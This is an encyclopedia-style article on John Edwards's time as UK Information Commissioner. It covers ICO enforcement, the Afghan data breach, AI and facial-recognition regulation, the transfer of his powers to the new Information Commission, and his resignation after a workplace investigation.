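The academic lawyer David Erdos made a narrower criticism that is harder to dismiss. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, Erdos (2025) noted that the ICO had issued no enforcement notices under the UK's main data protection law that year. These notices were one of the alternatives to fines that Edwards had promised to use more.

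Enforcement against companies then picked up sharply. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reported that the ICO imposed £33.8 million in data protection fines in 2025/26, although £18.3 million of that was still under appeal. The largest fine, £14.47 million, was against Reddit for using children's information unlawfully. These fines fit what Edwards had said in 2022 about targeting a few large cases, and they weaken the charge that the ICO had given up on fines, but they do not answer the complaint that he was too soft on the state.

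That complaint became most serious over a data breach related to Afghanistan. In February 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted outsider without realising that it contained about 33,000 lines of hidden data. The recipient passed it on, and a screenshot appeared on social media. The breach put lives at risk, and the government obtained a super-injunction, a court order that stopped anyone from reporting even that the order existed. In June 2024 the ICO decided not to open a formal investigation. The public learned of all this only when the court lifted the order in July 2025.

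Edwards defended the decision before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Information and data security across government* (2025) inquiry on 21 October. He said that the ICO already knew what had happened and that the ministry had commissioned its own thorough review. Much of the material was top secret, and he accepted responsibility for having too few staff with the clearance to read it. But he said he would have made the same choice with more cleared staff, because he thought their time was better spent elsewhere.

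The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked why the ICO had not kept a record at the time of how it reached the decision. Edwards said his staff could not take notes at the classified briefings, and that the office wrote the decision down only after the court lifted the order. He conceded that the order had not prevented the office from keeping a record. This was his weakest answer, since nobody can check his account of the reasoning against a document from 2024.

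Kit Malthouse, a former minister, said the ICO had settled the matter with "a few unrecorded meetings and a handshake". He argued that an investigation was also a deterrent, because no organisation wants to go through one. Edwards replied that the ICO had already investigated the same unit over emails sent in September 2021 that exposed recipients' addresses, and had fined the ministry £350,000. He denied that the ministry had ignored that lesson. The spreadsheet went out during the first investigation, which the ICO finished in December 2023.

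He was right about the dates. They support his view that formal investigations are slow, but they also mean the unit had no finding from the regulator to learn from when it made the second mistake.

Martin Wrigley made the opposite criticism, calling the £350,000 fine "completely trivial" because the government was only paying the money back to itself. Edwards agreed that fines were a blunt instrument and pointed to reprimands, enforcement notices and his quarterly meetings with senior officials. But he also told the committee that he had written to ministers in July about the public sector approach, warning that "it is not working well enough; we need to raise our game". The government later signed a memorandum with the ICO on raising standards.

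More than 70 organisations and experts have called for an inquiry into the ICO, according to the Open Rights Group. When Onwurah asked whether the Afghan case could have undermined public confidence in the ICO, Edwards said, "No, I don't think so."

### Artificial intelligence

Edwards approached AI mainly as a new use of personal information, to which data protection law already applied. In his ICO25 speech he promised to examine AI tools that screen job applicants. He was worried about neurodivergent people and people from ethnic minorities, who might not have been involved in developing the tools. In January 2025 he wrote to the Prime Minister with six commitments to support economic growth, including one to give businesses certainty about AI, according to Mondaq's *Information Commissioner's open letter to the UK Prime Minister*.

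Edwards told MPs in October 2025 that data protection law was "the primary form of regulation" for facial recognition. The police therefore had to show that their use of it was proportionate, taking account of how many people they scanned and how serious the offences were. He admitted that the right balance was not always obvious, and said many people would find it excessive that a police watchlist in South Wales reportedly included ticket touts. He was less confident about deepfakes, saying that individuals often made them and that the ICO found it difficult to intervene.

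The ICO made AI and biometrics one of its three priorities, and published a strategy on them in 2025/26. It audited police use of facial recognition and questioned the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It was still discussing its remaining concerns with those developers in spring 2026. On 31 March it published draft guidance on automated decisions. Edwards had tried to get a new privacy principle on that subject in New Zealand, but failed.

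Killock doubted that the ICO was ready for this work. He told Computer Weekly that as public bodies used more AI, the public would need "a strong regulator who will act as the first line of defence".

The ICO also demanded data from TikTok to find out how its recommendation algorithm used children's information to choose what they saw. TikTok appealed, arguing that its use of the information was journalistic or artistic, which the law treats differently. The company had already lost a preliminary ruling on the same argument in its appeal against a 2023 fine of about £12 million, and was appealing that ruling. Edwards expected a hearing on the data demand in autumn 2026, but he resigned that June.

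## From a single commissioner to the Information Commission

The Information Commissioner was a corporation sole, a legal form in which an office and all its powers belong to the one person who holds it. The ICO that Edwards led therefore had no powers of its own, and every fine, reprimand and freedom of information (FOI) ruling was legally his, even when his staff had done the work.

No commissioner could handle tens of thousands of complaints alone, so Edwards delegated. The ICO's *Scheme of Delegations* gave powers to particular grades and job roles, and gave strategic leadership to a management board. But staff and board members had only the authority he chose to give them, and he could not delegate some responsibilities. When he resigned, the government was already preparing to move his powers to the Information Commission, whose members would hold them collectively.

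### The case for a board

Ministers argued that a board would make the regulator's leadership more diverse and more resilient. A single commissioner can fall ill, leave or make a poor decision, and no colleague has the right to outvote them. Edwards, for example, could adopt the public sector approach without a board's agreement. Lord Leong, a government whip, told a House of Lords committee in March 2026 that the change would also bring the regulator into line with others such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. His speech is in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

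The plan had support from both main parties. The previous Conservative government proposed an Information Commission in its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, but that Bill lapsed before the 2024 general election. Labour revived the idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives in the March debate, backed the new structure but called such reform "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for an effective regulator.

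Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, also supported the change. In the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026), he said the office had worked towards it for some time and that "recent events" had brought the need for it "into even sharper focus". He said this less than a month after Edwards resigned.

### How the Commission works

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* creates the Commission, abolishes the office of Information Commissioner and transfers the Commissioner's functions to the new body. Older laws and documents that mention the Commissioner now generally apply to the Commission.

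The Commission can have between three and 14 members, although ministers can change the maximum. Executive members work for the Commission full time or as senior staff, while non-executive members oversee it from outside the management. Non-executives must be in the majority as far as practicable. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Say hello to the Information Commission*, non-executives can serve terms of up to seven years and set the executives' terms of employment.

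The law splits the old office's two jobs between a non-executive chair, who leads the board, and a chief executive, who runs the organisation. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) says the chair will keep the title of "Information Commissioner", which could confuse people used to the old system. Future holders of the title will share decisions with the other members and will not hold the powers personally.

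### New duties and powers

Parliament also changed what the regulator is for. Its principal objective in data protection is now to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. The first half restates an existing duty and the second is new. While pursuing that objective, the regulator must also consider:

- the desirability of promoting innovation;
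- the desirability of promoting competition;
- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime;
- the need to safeguard public and national security;
- the fact that children merit specific protection, because they may know less about the risks and their rights.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to remove the duties on innovation, competition, crime and security. Campaigners who supported him argued in the Open Rights Group's *DUA amendments supporting statements* (2024) that these aims would compete with enforcing the law. The government replied that the duties ranked below the principal objective and mostly formalised what the ICO already did.

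That ranking helps, but it does not settle how much protection, if any, the regulator should give up for a given gain in innovation. When Camrose asked in March 2026 how the Commission would balance people's rights against economic growth, Leong said he would have to come back to him. The duties had been in force since 20 August 2025, so Edwards was the first to work under them.

The Act also strengthened the regulator's powers to investigate. The regulator can require a person to attend an interview and answer questions, and knowingly or recklessly making a false statement in the interview is a crime. It can also make an organisation commission and pay for a report on a technical matter, such as how an encryption system works. The Act also requires the regulator to publish an annual account of its investigations, how long they took and which powers it used. This should give both sides better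 evidence in the dispute over enforcement that continued throughout Edwards's term.

Organisations must have a process for handling data protection complaints and must acknowledge each one within 30 days. This may settle some cases before they reach an overloaded regulator. But Clement-Jones feared that the changes to complaints would make it harder for people to challenge the misuse of their data.

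### Independence from ministers

The most serious objection to the new design was about appointments. Clement-Jones told the Lords committee that replacing one independent commissioner with a group largely chosen by the Secretary of State increased the risk of political interference. Leong replied that spreading responsibility across a board would make the regulator more independent.

Clement-Jones had proposed an alternative during the passage of the earlier Bill. Under his amendments, the King would have appointed the non-executive members on the recommendation of the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee. At least two of them would have been specifically responsible for overseeing complaints and people's data rights. Edwards had seen advantages in a similar idea when MPs questioned him in 2021.

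Ministers had always chosen the single Commissioner, so their role in appointments is not new. A minister who wanted a compliant regulator would now have to find several compliant people. But one government chose all seven of the first non-executive members at once. They have three-year terms, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning*, whereas Edwards had a five-year term. Members who hope for a second term may be reluctant to embarrass the minister who will decide on it.

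Clement-Jones also said the new structure gave the Secretary of State more influence over the Commission's strategic priorities. This criticism fits the Conservative Bill better than the 2025 Act. The earlier Bill would have let ministers dictate those priorities, but Labour dropped the provision, as the Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025) acknowledged. The Open Rights Group's *The ICO isn't working* (2024) reported that 28 civil society organisations and privacy experts had written to the European Commission about the earlier Bill, asking it to revoke the UK's adequacy decision if the Bill became law.

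### Edwards as first chair

Edwards was legally the first chair of the Information Commission, although he never led it as a working regulator. Under Schedule 14 of the 2025 Act, whoever was Information Commissioner when it came into force automatically became chair of the new body for the rest of his term as Commissioner.

The Schedule came into force on 20 August 2025, and Leong confirmed to peers that the Commissioner had assumed the role on that date. He was legally the chair, though "chair-designate" might describe his practical position better, because the Commission did not yet have any functions and he was still running the ICO as a corporation sole. Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* describes the person the government began recruiting in July 2026 as the "first chair", which is true only in that this person would be the first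 to lead a Commission with powers.

Edwards's five-year term was due to end in January 2027, and the government expected the new board to take over in early 2026, according to its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*. Even on that timetable, he would have chaired the working Commission for only about a year.

### The investigation and resignation

In February 2026 the ICO commissioned an independent workplace investigation after people raised concerns about Edwards's conduct. He voluntarily stepped back from his duties on 26 February but remained Commissioner.

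On 10 June the ICO (2026) announced that the investigation had found "a case to answer". The office could not decide what to do next, because the Commissioner was accountable to Parliament and was not an ICO employee. That decision fell to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw the ICO at the time. The corporation sole had left staff in an awkward position, able to commission an investigation into their own head but not to act on the result.

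Edwards resigned on 19 June with immediate effect. In a statement quoted by Markson (2026) in *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*, he said he had "not agreed with how that investigation has been conducted", but accepted that his position had become untenable. He said he had acknowledged from the start that he had sometimes "exercised poor judgement" and attempted humour that was "inappropriate and caused offence". He said he did not want to distract from the ICO's work.

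Liz Kendall, then the Science Secretary, rejected Edwards' explanation that the incidents were misplaced humour. She wrote that the investigation had "upheld multiple allegations made against him", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Liz Kendall, DSIT Minister, explains John Edwards' resignation as Information Commissioner*. On 8 July she told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the investigator had found "sexual harassment and bullying". *Former information commissioner seeks to sue woman who voiced concerns* (Lago, 2026) reported that Kendall also told the committee Edwards was preparing legal action against a person at the ICO who had raised concerns.

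Kendall's description is stronger than the ICO's first announcement. A "case to answer" usually means that there is enough evidence to require a response, whereas upholding an allegation means accepting it. The public cannot check either description against the full report because, according to News Made Clear's *UK data watchdog will not use agreements to bar staff* (2026), the ICO has released only an extract that leaves out the specific findings. In the extract, the investigator says it is for DSIT to decide whether to accept her findings and recommendations.

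Caution about publishing more is reasonable because details could identify the people who gave evidence. The ICO said in June that it was withholding further information to protect everyone involved. But without that information, nobody outside the process can assess Edwards's objection to how the investigator carried it out.

### Who ran the office

The Information Commissioner was a corporation sole, a legal body with only one member, so the law had to provide for times when that person could not act. Under Schedule 12 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the deputy commissioners had to carry out the Commissioner's functions if the office was vacant or the Commissioner was "for any reason unable to act". A Commissioner with more than one deputy had to specify in advance which functions each would carry out.

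The ICO did not use this rule when Edwards first stepped back. For the next 15 weeks, staff made decisions under powers he had already delegated, and he remained available for anything else. The ICO explained this arrangement to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter on 28 April. The arrangement kept ordinary work going, but it left the most important powers with Edwards, who was under investigation.

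That changed on 10 June, when the ICO treated him as temporarily unable to act. The powers he could not delegate passed to Arnold, who was a deputy commissioner as well as chief executive. Edwards had approved the scheme that named Arnold's role, when he last reviewed it in July 2025. DSIT also made Arnold the temporary accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for how a public body spends its money.

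The resignation left the office vacant, so Arnold kept the same powers under the part of the rule that covers vacancies. The ICO's existing non-executive directors and executive team stayed in place. The law ensured that the regulator always had someone who could lawfully make decisions, but for more than three months it replaced one powerful individual with another, who was also the chief executive and accounting officer.

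### The transfer on 30 September

The Commission replaced the single commissioner several months late. In March 2026 Clement-Jones pressed Leong for a date, saying that any private business would have one. Leong could only promise "later in spring", because the government had not finished appointing the board. He also said the current Information Commissioner would be chair, although Edwards had stepped back from his duties almost three weeks earlier.

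DSIT named the seven non-executive members on 15 July: Laurie Benson, Maggie Carver, Stephen Cohen, Sukhvinder Kaur-Stubbs, Gary Kildare, Scott McPherson and Hilary Newiss. Privacy Laws & Business, a specialist publisher, noted that their varied experience did not include data protection law. Edwards had spent most of his career in that field. The Commission's staff can provide legal advice, but its members will have to judge that advice when they disagree about a difficult case.

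The Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. By then the government had moved responsibility for the regulator from DSIT to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), DCMS stressed that the regulator's role and powers had not changed and that it would continue to oversee both data protection and FOI.

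The Information Commission started without a permanent chair or chief executive. Arnold became interim chief executive on a two-year term dating from an appointment in mid-2025. Applications to be chair had closed on 19 August, but the government was still recruiting at the handover. On 26 November DCMS described the board as seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, with no chair.

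### The Monaghan review

The investigation had covered one man's conduct, not how the organisation had responded to people's concerns or whether its structure had made them harder to raise. On 8 July, Kendall announced a wider review of the ICO's culture, accountability and governance. An ICO spokesperson said the office and DSIT would commission it jointly.

Staff waited more than four months for the review to begin. In August the regulator refused to disclose the draft terms of reference, saying this could prejudice its "work as a regulator more broadly" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy watchdog withholds post-Edwards review details over risk to ICO work*). The refusal was awkward because the regulator decides whether other public authorities have good reasons for withholding documents.

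PCS, a civil service union, considered the draft terms too narrow. It wanted current and former staff to be able to contribute, and ministers and Parliament to oversee the work. PCS and another union, the FDA, also asked the Commission to release people from non-disclosure agreements that might stop them giving evidence. News Made Clear, summarising a BBC report, said on 21 November that the government had given an assurance that the Commission would not use such agreements to prevent anyone from taking part. Business Quarter's *Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (2026) also reported this commitment. The assurance covers evidence to the review and does not free people to speak elsewhere.

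Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, launched the review on 26 November and appointed Karon Monaghan KC, a barrister who specialises in employment and equality law, to lead it. Nandy (2026), in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*, said Monaghan would work independently of both the department and the Commission. The final terms of reference, which the department drew up in consultation with the Commission, ask her to examine:

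- the organisation's culture and norms of behaviour;
- how people raise concerns, and how the organisation hears, assesses and acts on them;
- how leadership, accountability and governance work in practice;
- the relationship between the regulator and the department that oversees it.

Monaghan will not reopen the investigation into Edwards or make findings about the conduct or performance of named individuals. This should make it easier for staff to speak openly, and it avoids investigating the same allegations twice. It also means that if senior people knew about the problems and failed to act, Monaghan can describe a failure of the system but cannot hold any of them responsible.

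The unions got some of what they asked for. Current and former staff can take part voluntarily, and the review covers the department's own relationship with the regulator. Nandy promised to publish the report and give it to Parliament, although that falls short of parliamentary oversight. PCS welcomed the launch and said its campaign had secured "significant changes". Nandy expects Monaghan to report in the first three months of 2027.
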